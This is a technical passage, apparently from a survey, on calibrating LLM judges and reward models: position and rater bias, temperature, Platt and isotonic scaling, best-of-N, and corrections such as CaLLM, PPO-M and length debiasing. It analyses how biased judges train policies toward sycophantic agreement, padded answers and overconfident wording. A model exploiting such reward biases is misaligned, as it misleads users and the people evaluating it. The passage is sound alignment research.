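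Position bias dropped because the training target had no preference for either position. Li and colleagues included every training comparison in both orders and switched the label accordingly, so a judge that learned the target had to lose its own preference. Had the target favored agreement, the same training would have taught the judge to favor agreement. The scoring rule penalizes a judge for removing a human lean. If 60 percent of the population prefers the agreeing answer, a judge that gives it only a 30 percent chance has an expected Brier penalty 0.09 higher than a judge that gives it 60 percent.

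Few datasets have enough raters per comparison, so Li and colleagues replaced the human population in these experiments with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which provided the training labels while playing randomly chosen personas. The trained judges therefore inherited any lean that Gemini showed across its personas, and the calibration results measure agreement with Gemini's votes.

### Bias that raters share

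Collecting more labels reduces random error but leaves any lean the raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest for example that sustained strain at work, such as from reading distressing material, may lead raters to favor answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

Suppose that a share $f$ of the labels comes from raters in this state, and that it raises their probability of choosing the validating answer by $\delta$. If the probability would otherwise be $p_0$, the labels as a whole have a probability of

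$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, a pair that should split evenly splits 53 to 47. This gives the validating answer a reward lead of 0.12, which multiplies its odds by 3.3 at $\beta = 10$. The lead doesn't depend on the number of labels, so more labels only make the estimate of the shifted preference more precise. The gain in precision is smaller when raters share an employer and a workload. For example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

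Developers often check label quality by measuring agreement between raters, but a shared lean can increase agreement. If each rater independently chooses the validating answer 60 percent of the time, two raters agree on 52 percent of comparisons. If strain raises that probability to 75 percent for everyone, they agree on 62.5 percent. Testing the reward model on new labels from the same raters doesn't reveal the shift either, because the new labels also contain it.

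Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis. They have no data from raters, their values for $f$ and $\delta$ are illustrative, and most of the public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation. Testing the idea directly would require records of what each rater had read and when, which AI companies don't publish.

Some evidence suggests that less consistent raters also lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same exchange of greetings at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. The link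 between consistency and higher scores may be partly mechanical, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Even so, the choice of raters can substantially change the target a judge is calibrated to.

Consistency checks can also miss differences in how raters interpret a criterion. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can apply their reading with perfect consistency. A reward model trained mostly on ratings from the second kind of rater would learn to reward comfort, and Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeating the questions wouldn't reveal this.

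### When a lean is information

To call a human preference a bias, we need a standard other than the preference itself. Physiology provides one for the question about muscle and fat. But it is hard to name any standard for the tone of a condolence letter except what people like, and a judge that "corrected" their taste would be less accurate.

Some researchers aim to represent people's preferences faithfully. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward models together so that the share of them favoring an answer matches the share of people who favor it. On real preference datasets, two to four reward models matched people's splits better than any single one could. If 60 percent of people prefer a gentle answer and 40 percent a blunt one, the ensemble keeps both views, while a majority label would drop the minority's. Shapira and Procaccia,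 who wrote the analysis of sycophancy with Benadè, also co-wrote this paper, and the two projects are compatible. A faithful record of preferences is useful for questions of taste, but for questions of fact it also preserves popular misconceptions.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It argues that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its social role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. On this view, the same reassuring answer might be right from a companion and wrong from a tutor. In the experiment where most people chose the sycophantic AI, someone who wanted to feel understood may have chosen well, while someone who needed advice may not have. A preference dataset would give both choices the same label.

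Any such standard needs its own judge, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to decide which claims were valid. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of human experts on 93 percent of 99 test cases. It had separate categories for contested claims and for claims that rest on faith or values, so it didn't have to call every claim true or false. On contested moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more validating answer by a margin of 19.6 percentage points. It isn't possible to establish from the votes or the model's judgments how much of that margin is a mistake.

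## What recalibrating the score alone can and cannot change

Developers can correct a judge's stated probabilities without retraining it. They collect cases with known outcomes and fit a function that converts each old score into a new one. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression all work this way. The function's only input is the score, so two answers with the same old score also get the same new score, even if one is padded and the other is plain.

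### Three ways to adjust a score

All three methods need a set of cases that the judge didn't train on, each with a score and an outcome of 1 or 0. For a reward model, each outcome has to be a label for whether the answer is good, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that such labels are harder to collect than comparisons.

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling use the logit of the judge's probability, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number $T$ and converts the result back into a probability with the logistic function $\sigma$:

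$$\hat p = \sigma(z/T).$$

A $T$ above 1 moves every probability toward one half, and a $T$ below 1 moves it toward 0 or 1. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the best logarithmic score on the held-out set. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made the method popular. Fitting $T$ alone reduced the ECE of one image classifier in the paper from 16.5 percent to 1.3 percent.

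Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, adds an intercept:

$$\hat p = \sigma(az + b), \qquad a > 0.$$

Engineers fit $a$ and $b$ in the same way. Temperature scaling is the special case with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$.

Isotonic regression finds the step function that never decreases and comes closest to the outcomes in squared error, without assuming a formula for the curve. Suppose a judge scores 40 answers, 10 each at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 5, 7, 6 and 9 of them, respectively, are good. The observed frequencies rise from 0.5 to 0.7, fall to 0.6 and rise to 0.9. Isotonic regression merges the two groups that are out of order and gives both groups their combined frequency, so the new scores are 0.5, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.9.

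The overconfident alternative to the padding judge shows how the methods differ. It scores every padded answer 0.90 and every plain answer 0.95, but only 40 percent of the padded answers and 60 percent of the plain ones are good.

| | Padded answers | Plain answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.425 |
| Temperature scaling ($T \approx 45$) | 0.512 | 0.516 | 0.098 |
| Platt scaling ($a \approx 1.09$, $b \approx -2.79$) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
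| Isotonic regression | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

Temperature scaling can't move a probability across one half, so it can't correct a judge that overrates nearly everything. Platt scaling can, because it also fits an intercept. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found a similar difference between the methods when calibrating language models' confidence in their code edits. Replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed the expected calibration error by 0.01 to 0.03, while replacing it with temperature scaling raised the error by up to 0.18.

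Recalibration fully corrects the rival judge's gradient in the padding logit, changing it from −0.0125 to the true value of −0.05. It does not change the padding judge, whose scores of 0.8 and 0.2 already match the observed frequencies. The best fit for that judge therefore has $T = 1$, $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and isotonic regression returns the same two scores.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) applied isotonic regression to a jury of three language models that graded diagnoses more strictly than a panel of medical experts. The researchers used 330 expert evaluations to fit a separate curve for each model and grading criterion. This removed the average gap between the jury and the experts and brought the jury members' scores much closer together. It also compressed the scores, because the curves raised low grades but couldn't raise any grade above the maximum of 5.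 The curves never reversed the order of two grades from the same jury member on the same criterion, so any preference a jury member had for diagnoses written in a certain style remained.

### Best-of-N and linear rescaling

Let $m$ be a strictly increasing recalibration function, such as temperature scaling or Platt scaling. Then $m(s_i) > m(s_j)$ exactly when $s_i > s_j$, so the answer with the highest score before recalibration also has the highest score after it. The best-of-N choice therefore stays the same for every prompt and every $N$. The judge's accuracy on pairs of answers and its AUC don't change either.

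*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to imitate best-of-N, so that users get similar answers from a single sample. The training objective also uses only the order of the rewards, so it is equally insensitive to recalibration.

Isotonic regression can merge neighboring scores, which creates ties. The old winner still has the top score but may now share it with other answers, and the choice then depends on how the system breaks ties. These ties can occasionally help. In the earlier example with easy and hard prompts, the answers scored 0.8 on hard prompts were always wrong, while 20 percent of those scored 0.2 were good. A single curve for all prompts changes nothing, because the judge is calibrated overall. A separate curve for hard prompts would give both groups a score of 0.18, because their original scores are in the wrong order. All the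 candidates for a hard prompt would then tie, and best-of-N would choose among them at random. With 64 candidates per prompt, the share of good winners would rise from 44 to about 53 percent. Preferring the answers scored 0.2 on hard prompts would be better still, but no increasing function of the score can rank them above those scored 0.8.

Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order, so recalibration can affect it. The effect is simple if the new reward is a linear function of the old one, $ar + b$ with $a > 0$. The exact solution of the penalized objective becomes

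$$\frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta(a r(y) + b)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{\beta(a r(y') + b)}} = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{(a\beta)\, r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, e^{(a\beta)\, r(y')}}.$$

Differences in a Bradley-Terry reward are already log-odds, so temperature scaling and Platt scaling only rescale the reward. Any intercept cancels, so training on the rescaled reward at pressure $\beta$ produces the same policy as training on the original reward at pressure $a\beta$, where $a$ is the slope of the rescaling.

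In the muscle example, agreeing answers had a reward lead of 0.41, and training at $\beta = 5$ raised their share from 20 to 66 percent. Applying a temperature of 2 halves the lead, so the share rises only to 41 percent. The policy still moves toward agreement, but by less, and doubling $\beta$ would restore the full increase.

A temperature above 1 can still help if an overconfident reward model exaggerates small differences, because softening its scores keeps the policy closer to the starting model. Lowering $\beta$ would do the same without labels.

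### When a nonlinear correction changes the preference

Isotonic regression stretches some differences between rewards and shrinks others. Platt scaling does too if developers train on probabilities instead of log-odds. This uneven rescaling can change which of two options has the higher average reward.

Suppose a judge scores every padded answer 0.6, half the plain answers 0.9 and the other half 0.2. The average is 0.60 for padded answers and 0.55 for plain ones, so the reward tilt favors padding by 0.05. Suppose also that 40 percent of the answers scored 0.6 are good, compared with 95 percent of those scored 0.9 and 10 percent of those scored 0.2. After isotonic regression, the averages are 0.40 for padded answers and 0.525 for plain ones, so the tilt correctly favors plain answers by 0.125. Recalibration works here because no padded answer shares a score with a plain one, so you can tell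 from the score which kind of answer it is.

No increasing function can reverse the preference if one group's scores are higher throughout the distribution. Let the possible scores be $v_1 < v_2 < \dots < v_K$. A group's average after recalibration is

$$\mathbb{E}[m(S)] = m(v_1) + \sum_{k=2}^{K} \big[m(v_k) - m(v_{k-1})\big]\, P(S \ge v_k).$$

For example, an answer with a score of $v_3$ gets the steps from $v_1$ to $v_2$ and from $v_2$ to $v_3$. If $m$ never decreases, no step is negative. If the share of padded answers at or above each score is also at least as large as the share of plain answers, then every term in the sum is at least as large for padded answers, and so is their average, for any such $m$. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance, and *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) defines it by this property.

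The padding judge gives 0.8 to 60 percent of padded answers and 40 percent of plain ones, and 0.2 to the rest. After any recalibration, the tilt toward padding is

$$0.2 \times \big[m(0.8) - m(0.2)\big],$$

which is positive for every strictly increasing function. A developer could shrink the tilt by moving the two scores closer together, but that would also destroy the judge's information about quality and its calibration.

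The same reasoning applies to optimization pressure. The weight $e^{\beta r}$ that training gives an answer increases with its reward, and an answer's chance of winning best-of-N increases with its score. If padded answers score higher throughout the distribution, they become more common at every $\beta$ in the exact solution and at every $N$. The reversals in the earlier examples with rare high scores could happen only because the two distributions crossed, with plain answers scoring lower on average but having the highest scores.

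When the distributions cross, some increasing functions favor padded answers and others favor plain ones. For instance, a function that is almost flat except for one large step favors plain answers if the step is at a score that more plain answers than padded ones reach. Which group the judge prefers on average therefore depends on the scale. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, discuss the same problem in surveys where people call themselves very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. Which group is happier on average can depend on how researchers convert these categories into amounts of happiness. In nine prominent areas of happiness research, the data did not meet the conditions for ranking the groups without further assumptions.

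Developers can also change the scale of the scores deliberately. *InfAlign* (2024) transforms the reward so that the trained policy suits the procedure that will later select among its answers. This changes which high-scoring answers the policy favors, but the judge still determines how the answers rank.

### Removing a preference for the first answer

An intercept can remove a judge's position bias if the bias is uniform. Let $d$ be the judge's estimate of how much better the first answer is than the second, in log-odds, and let $\kappa$ be its preference for the first position. The judge's probability that the first answer wins is

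$$P(\text{first wins}) = \sigma(d + \kappa).$$

Suppose the judge gives the first of two equally good answers a 70 percent chance, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of 0.85. If the second answer is better by 0.5, the judge gives the first one a 59 percent chance and chooses it. If the answers swap places, the judge chooses the better one, which now comes first. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.85$ lowers the 59 percent to 38 percent, and the judge then chooses the better answer in either order.

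This is consistent with the result about increasing functions. Recalibration keeps the order of the probabilities across comparisons, but each verdict depends on whether the probability for that comparison is above or below one half, and an intercept can move it across that threshold. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes a verdict.

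The correction doesn't require ground truth. If the order is random, the first answer should win half the time on average, so any excess comes from the position. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) uses this to estimate the shift from the judge's average probability for the first answer. Statisticians have modeled order effects in paired comparisons since at least 1977, as *DIAL* notes. The shift has to be estimated separately for each judge. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated position effects of −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5, where negative numbers mean a preference for the second answer. A single intercept also can't remove a preference that varies with the task or the difficulty of the comparison.

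A preference for long answers can't be estimated this way. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, model the log-odds that answer $a$ beats answer $b$, when $a$ comes first, as

$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c\,(x_a - x_b) + \kappa,$$

where $\theta$ is quality, $x$ is a feature such as length, and $c$ is the judge's bias toward that feature. Adding $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every probability unchanged. The comparisons therefore can't distinguish a judge that favors long answers from one that correctly finds them better. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, where every value of $c$ fitted equally well. The position preference escapes this problem because the same two answers can appear in either order, while their lengths stay with them.

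Many developers instead show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this removes the preference for a position but weakens the judge's response to quality. Let $D$ be the probability that the judge chooses the first of two equally good answers minus the probability that it chooses the second. For answers of nearly equal quality, the log-odds of the averaged preference change $1 - D^2$ times as fast with quality as the judge's own log-odds do. A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90 percent of the time has a $D$ of 0.8, so averaging leaves 36 percent of its sensitivity. For the judge Llama-4-Scout, the averaged verdicts had 54 percent of the sensitivity measured after accounting for position. Estimating the position effect avoids this loss, and in the paper's four datasets it improved the logarithmic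 score on held-out comparisons by 14 to 23 percent.

Adjusting the intercept improves individual verdicts and can strengthen the judge's signal, but it does little to change the policy that training produces if the order of the answers is already random.

### Weak and confident verdicts

Developers can also keep the judge's probability instead of recording only which answer won. Suppose a judge compares agreeing answers with equally good corrections and gives agreement a 55 percent chance of winning every time. If developers record only the more likely winner, agreement wins every comparison, as if the judge were certain. If they use $2p - 1$ as the reward, where $p$ is the stated probability, agreement earns 0.10 per comparison instead of 1.

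Using a judge's probabilities instead of rounded verdicts barely changes the reward when the judge is confident. At 95 percent confidence, the reward is 0.90 instead of 1, so a judge that confidently favors agreement still trains the policy in nearly the same way. Rounding the padding judge's scores to 1 and 0 raises its tilt toward padding from 0.12 to 0.20, and using its probabilities only brings the tilt back to 0.12.

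Using the judge's probabilities instead of counting wins and losses changes the direction of training if low-confidence verdicts mostly favor one kind of answer and confident verdicts favor the other. Suppose the judge gives padded answers a 55 percent chance of being better in 60 percent of comparisons and a 10 percent chance in the rest. Scoring each win as +1 and each loss as −1 gives padding an average reward of $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.20$. Scoring each comparison as the probability of winning minus the probability of losing gives $0.6 \times 0.10 - 0.4 \times 0.80 = -0.26$.

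This benefit comes from avoiding rounding. If the judge sampled its verdicts from its stated probabilities, agreement in the 55 percent example would win 55 comparisons out of 100 and lose 45, for the same average of 0.10. Calibration matters because the weights are only as good as the probabilities. An overconfident judge that states 95 percent when it is right only half the time gives its guesses almost full weight, and recalibration can correct that.

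### A test with an adapting agent

Liu (2026), in *Calibrating the Evaluator*, tested whether this kind of feedback reduces the influence of a judge's preferences on an agent. The agent chose among 11 prompting strategies, such as reasoning step by step, and gave each one a weight that determined how often it used that strategy. In each round, it answered a task with a sampled strategy and with a fixed baseline, and the judge compared the two answers. A win multiplied the strategy's weight by 1.08, a loss multiplied it by 0.96, and the weights were then rescaled to add up to 1. The language model itself didn't change.

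In the calibrated version, the judge stated a probability $c$ that the strategy's answer was better, and the agent added $0.08 \times (2c - 1)$ to the strategy's weight. A probability near 0.5 therefore had almost no effect. About 31 percent of the stated probabilities were between 0.4 and 0.6.

The experiment measured how much training on one type of task affected later training on another. The agent trained on text tasks alone, on visual tasks alone, and on each type after the other, with 30 rounds per phase and five random seeds. The visual tasks were text descriptions of visual problems. If $\mathbf{w}_V$ contains the weights after training only on visual tasks and $\mathbf{w}_{T \to V}$ those after text and then visual tasks, the coupling is

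$$\gamma_{T \to V} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{w}_{T \to V} - \mathbf{w}_V \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{w}_V \rVert}.$$

A coupling of zero means that the earlier training left no trace.

| Feedback | Text, then visual | Visual, then text |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 0.924 | 1.580 |
| Win or loss, with equal steps for both | 0.868 | 1.024 |
| Stated probability | 0.744 | 0.806 |

Using probabilities reduced coupling by 49 percent when text tasks followed visual ones and by 20 percent in the other direction. The standard rule rewards a win more than it punishes a loss, so Liu also ran a control with 6 percent steps for both wins and losses. Compared with this control, using probabilities reduced coupling by 21 percent when text followed visual tasks and by 14 percent in the other direction. Equal steps alone produced nearly three quarters of the total drop when text followed visual tasks.

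The control doesn't isolate calibration, because the calibrated version also replaced multiplication with addition. Unlike addition, multiplication gives a strategy with a larger weight a larger gain from each win, so an early lead compounds. The step sizes also differ. For a strategy with an equal share of the weight (1/11), a fully confident win adds 0.08 under the new rule, while a win under the old rule adds about 0.007. Either change could affect how long the effects of earlier training last, even if the judge were equally confident in every verdict. Testing the effect of confidence would require a control that uses the same additive rule but rounds the probabilities to 0 or 1.

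The calibration step is also doubtful. After the first 10 rounds of each phase, Liu fitted an isotonic regression to the latest 10 data points, each pairing a stated probability with a binary outcome. The paper describes no independent source of correct verdicts, so the outcomes seem to be the judge's own. If each outcome only records whether the judge's probability was above one half, isotonic regression fits the data perfectly with a single step from 0 to 1. That would turn the probabilities back into wins and losses and remove the effect the experiment was meant to test. Wherever the outcomes came from, 10 data points are too few to fit a reliable curve.

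Liu also describes the experiment inconsistently. The abstract and results name GLM5.2 as the judge, but the experimental setup names GPT-4o, and the main reduction is given as 20 to 49 percent in some places and 23 to 31 percent in others. Liu averages the results over five seeds but doesn't report how much they varied between seeds. Another control limited answers to 500 characters, but Liu reports only its calibrated results, so it doesn't establish a reduction.

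Even a clear reduction in coupling wouldn't mean that the agent behaved better, because coupling compares two trained agents with each other, not with an agent that uses the best strategies. Coupling would be close to zero if the judge always led the agent to the same bad strategy, or if the feedback were too weak to teach the agent anything.

Liu suggests that the remaining coupling of about 0.8 reflects justified preferences, because the judge expresses them with high confidence. This is conjecture, since the experiment has no ground truth to check those preferences against, and a confident bias toward padded answers would produce the same coupling.

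### Reward models that favor confident wording

A directional bias in the judge can cause miscalibration in the confidence that the policy states in its own answers. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, studied reward models that favor answers stating high confidence. Training on such a reward model can make the policy overconfident.

The researchers used RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. They added a line stating high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3) and recorded which version received the higher reward. One column shows ArmoRM, a public reward model, and the other two show a Llama 3 reward model before and after a correction called PPO-M. Ties are left out.

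| | ArmoRM | Llama 3, before | Llama 3, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers high confidence on the same better answer | 97% | 97% | 64% |
| Prefers high confidence on the same worse answer | 87% | 94% | 38% |
| Prefers the better answer with low confidence to the worse one with high confidence | 41% | 48% | 69% |
| Prefers the better answer when neither states a confidence | 92% | 83% | 82% |

Before the correction, both models almost always preferred the more confident of two otherwise identical answers, even when it was the worse one. Recalibrating their scores with a strictly increasing function wouldn't help, because it wouldn't change which answer scores higher.

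The two corrections that Leng and colleagues proposed therefore use the stated confidence as well as the score. Both modify Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model on copies of each answer that state high and low confidence. Its loss function trains the model to give a higher score to the high-confidence copy of the better answer and to the low-confidence copy of the worse one.

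PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for what remains, and compares it with a running average $\bar r$ of past rewards. With the stated confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5).$$

Stating a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to the score of an answer one point above the average and subtracts 0.8 from the score of an answer one point below it. PPO-C relies on the reward model to identify good answers, so if the reward model overrates padded answers, PPO-C also trains the policy to state high confidence in them.

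The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Llama 3 8B model on six sets of questions, which it answered with step-by-step reasoning. For all three trained versions, some of the training prompts asked for a confidence rating.

| | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary reward model | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
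| CommonsenseQA | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Object Counting | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Training on the ordinary reward model worsened calibration on four of the six sets. The exceptions were arithmetic and counting, where accuracy rose by at least 12 percentage points, which closed some of the gap between confidence and accuracy. On those two sets, the AUC of the stated confidence was almost exactly 0.5, so the confidence no longer helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Both corrections gave a lower ECE than the ordinary reward model on every set. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the corrected policies scored about as well as one trained with standard PPO.

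These experiments used small models from 2024, but they isolate the cause because PPO-M and the ordinary version differed only in the reward model. They also show that ECE alone is not enough to measure success, since a policy's confidence can move closer to its accuracy on average while becoming a poorer guide to which answers are right. On TruthfulQA, PPO-C reduced the ECE from 0.44 before reinforcement learning to 0.33, but the AUC of the stated confidence fell from 0.57 to 0.52.

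## Corrections that use features of the answer

A correction that uses padding as well as the score can fix the padding judge, but recalibrating the score alone can't. The correction replaces the judge's two scores with four, one for each combination of old score and answer type (padded or plain), so that the average score for each type matches its true rate. This changes the gradient in the padding logit from +0.03 to the correct −0.05. It also changes best-of-N selection, because a plain answer that used to score 0.8 now beats a padded one that used to score the same.

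This repair requires labels for whether answers are good and someone who knows that padding matters. Published methods differ mainly in how they meet or avoid these two requirements.

### Calibration within groups

*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* introduces CaLLM, which adjusts a judge's confidence after it compares two answers. CaLLM uses human choices to multicalibrate the judge, so that the judge's confidence in an answer matches how often people choose that answer within many groups of comparisons at once.

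CaLLM turns each known bias into a set of groups. It first labels the two answers A and B by a rule that depends on neither the verdict nor the human choice, such as the alphabetical order of the models that wrote them. It then groups the comparisons by position (whether A appears first or second), length (whether A is shorter than B, equally long or longer) and family (whether A, B, both or neither came from the judge's own family of models).

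Let $f$ be the judge's confidence that a person would prefer the answer shown first, and let $Y$ be 1 if the person did and 0 otherwise. The bias of the judge on a group $g$ is

$$\text{bias}_g(f) = \max_{I}\; \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f \;\big|\; \text{comparison in } g,\; f \in I\,\big]\Big|,$$

where $I$ runs over bands of confidence, such as 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1. The formula takes the average residual in each band and keeps the largest, ignoring its sign. The bands prevent overconfidence at high scores from canceling underconfidence at low ones.

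The same formula works for single answers. The padding judge's average residual for padded answers is −0.13 at a score of 0.8 and −0.20 at a score of 0.2, so its bias on that group is 0.20. Its bias on plain answers is also 0.20, but the residuals are positive.

### Groups that the correction can't identify

The paper's Proposition 1 considers a judge that always states a confidence of one half. Suppose that in a quarter of comparisons only the first answer cites a source, and that people prefer the first answer in 90 percent of these and in about 37 percent of the others. They prefer the first answer half the time overall, so the judge is perfectly calibrated, but its bias on the comparisons where only the first answer cites a source is 0.40. The proposition gives such a case for a group of any size. If the group covers no more than half the comparisons, the bias can be as large as 0.5.

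This judge gives a policy nothing to learn, so its hidden error does no harm in training, unlike the padding judge's.

The proposition also establishes a limit on CaLLM itself. CaLLM doesn't work on the text directly but on a representation of it, a list of numbers computed by a language model. If that list is the same for every comparison, as in the proof, no correction based on it can treat comparisons with a cited source differently. For a judge with a single confidence band that is exactly calibrated on everything the representation can express, the remaining bias satisfies

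$$\text{bias}_g \;\le\; \frac{\lambda\,\varphi}{P(g)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the typical size of the part of the judge's error that the representation can't predict, $\varphi$ is the same quantity for group membership, and $P(g)$ is the group's share of comparisons. In the example, $\lambda\varphi$ is 0.10 and $P(g)$ is 0.25, so the limit is 0.40, which the judge reaches. Because $\lambda$ and $\varphi$ are multiplied, the bias disappears if the representation fully predicts either the judge's error or group membership. CaLLM can therefore remove a bias without identifying which comparisons belong to the group, as long as it can predict where the judge errs.

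Developers who know about a bias can add group membership to the representation as an extra input, which makes $\varphi$ zero. The remaining bias comes only from the calibration procedure's tolerance, divided by the share of comparisons in the group and band. The guarantee is therefore weak for rare groups, whose errors are also the hardest to estimate.

### Results on five benchmarks

The researchers tested CaLLM on Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, which stated its confidence in words. They subtracted one answer's representation from the other's, compressed the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers, and added the judge's confidence as another input. A program called MCGrad then searched these inputs for groups in which the judge was miscalibrated. The researchers kept all comparisons on the same prompt together, in either the fitting data or the test data.

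The researchers measured error by sorting each group's comparisons by confidence, keeping a running total of the residuals, and taking the difference between the total's highest and lowest values. The table shows this error as a percentage for the worst length group, along with accuracy and the logarithmic score.

| | PKU | Chatbot Arena | PPE | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 73,900 | 53,800 | 10,200 | 3,000 | 709 |
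| Length error, original judge | 22.5 | 16.2 | 16.1 | 13.1 | 16.2 |
| Length error, CaLLM | 5.6 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 13.5 |
| Length error, CaLLM with named groups | 2.8 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 12.3 |
| Accuracy, original judge | 63% | 63% | 64% | 86% | 79% |
| Accuracy, CaLLM | 69% | 68% | 67% | 93% | 81% |
| Logarithmic score, original judge | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Logarithmic score, temperature scaling | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
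| Logarithmic score, CaLLM | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Across the datasets, CaLLM reduced position error by a median of 64 percent, length error by 60 percent and family error by 46 percent, without being given the groups. The best of the competing corrections reduced these errors by 36, 22 and 31 percent. CaLLM helped least on MT-Bench, the smallest dataset, where it barely changed the family error.

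On every dataset except RewardBench, temperature scaling alone achieved most of the improvement in the logarithmic score. The advantage of using features is clearer in the length errors, which were at least 27 percent lower with CaLLM than with the better of temperature scaling and Platt scaling. A developer who looked only at the logarithmic score would underestimate this advantage.

Accuracy improved because the correction can reverse verdicts. If it raises a confidence from 0.45 to 0.60, and 0.60 is right for such cases, the new verdict is correct 60 percent of the time and the old one 40 percent. The paper proves that under exact multicalibration, such reversals can only raise accuracy on average.

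CaLLM also reduced errors on groups that nobody had named. The researchers divided comparisons into 1,000 groups based on their representations, and the worst group error fell by a median of 52 percent. On PKU, a classifier given CaLLM's inputs identified a comparison's position group no better than chance, but the position error still fell from 12.3 to 2.8, as the product $\lambda\varphi$ allows.

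All these tests score judges on existing comparisons, and none involved training a policy on the corrected judge, so the results don't establish that it would stop a policy from drifting toward long answers. Another limitation is that only RewardBench's labels come from manual checks of which answer is correct. The labels for the other four datasets record which answer people preferred or found more helpful. If people give long answers too much credit, a judge calibrated to those labels within length groups will do the same.

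### Subtracting the reward that length predicts

Huang and colleagues avoid labels altogether. They assume that a reward is the sum of the answer's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length, and they estimate the bonus from the rewards themselves:

1. Score a large set of answers with the reward model and record each answer's length in characters.
2. For each length, estimate the average reward of answers of about that length. The preferred version fits a smooth curve, giving nearby lengths more weight and outliers less.
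3. Subtract the curve's value from each answer's reward.

Suppose that answers of about 500 characters average a reward of 1.0 and answers of about 2,000 characters average 1.6. Subtracting these averages lowers a long answer's reward from 2.0 to 0.4 and a short answer's from 1.7 to 0.7, so the short answer now ranks higher. Correcting 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

Across 33 reward models on RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character reduced it only to 0.21, partly because it made some reward models prefer short answers. Combining the curve with the fixed penalty improved RewardBench scores by 3.1 points on average, and the few reward models that got worse lost at most about a point.

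Huang and colleagues also used the corrected rewards to train policies. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts. The researchers used the corrected rewards to pick the best and worst answer to each prompt, then trained the models on these pairs by direct preference optimization, which adjusts a policy to favor the better answer in each pair. Win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark were about 9.5 points higher for Llama and 7 points higher for Gemma than after training on the original rewards. However, this benchmark adjusts win rates to discount length, so it relies on the same assumption as the correction, that length deserves no credit. Performance on eight other benchmarks, including tests of knowledge and arithmetic, fell during training, but less with the corrected rewards than with the original ones.

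Despite its name, the method uses no outcomes, so it can't calibrate the reward model in the strict sense.

### Making verdicts consistent across orders

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CalibraEval*, correct a judge's preference for an answer's position or for the letter that labels it. For each pair of answers, they ask the judge three times for its probability of choosing option A:

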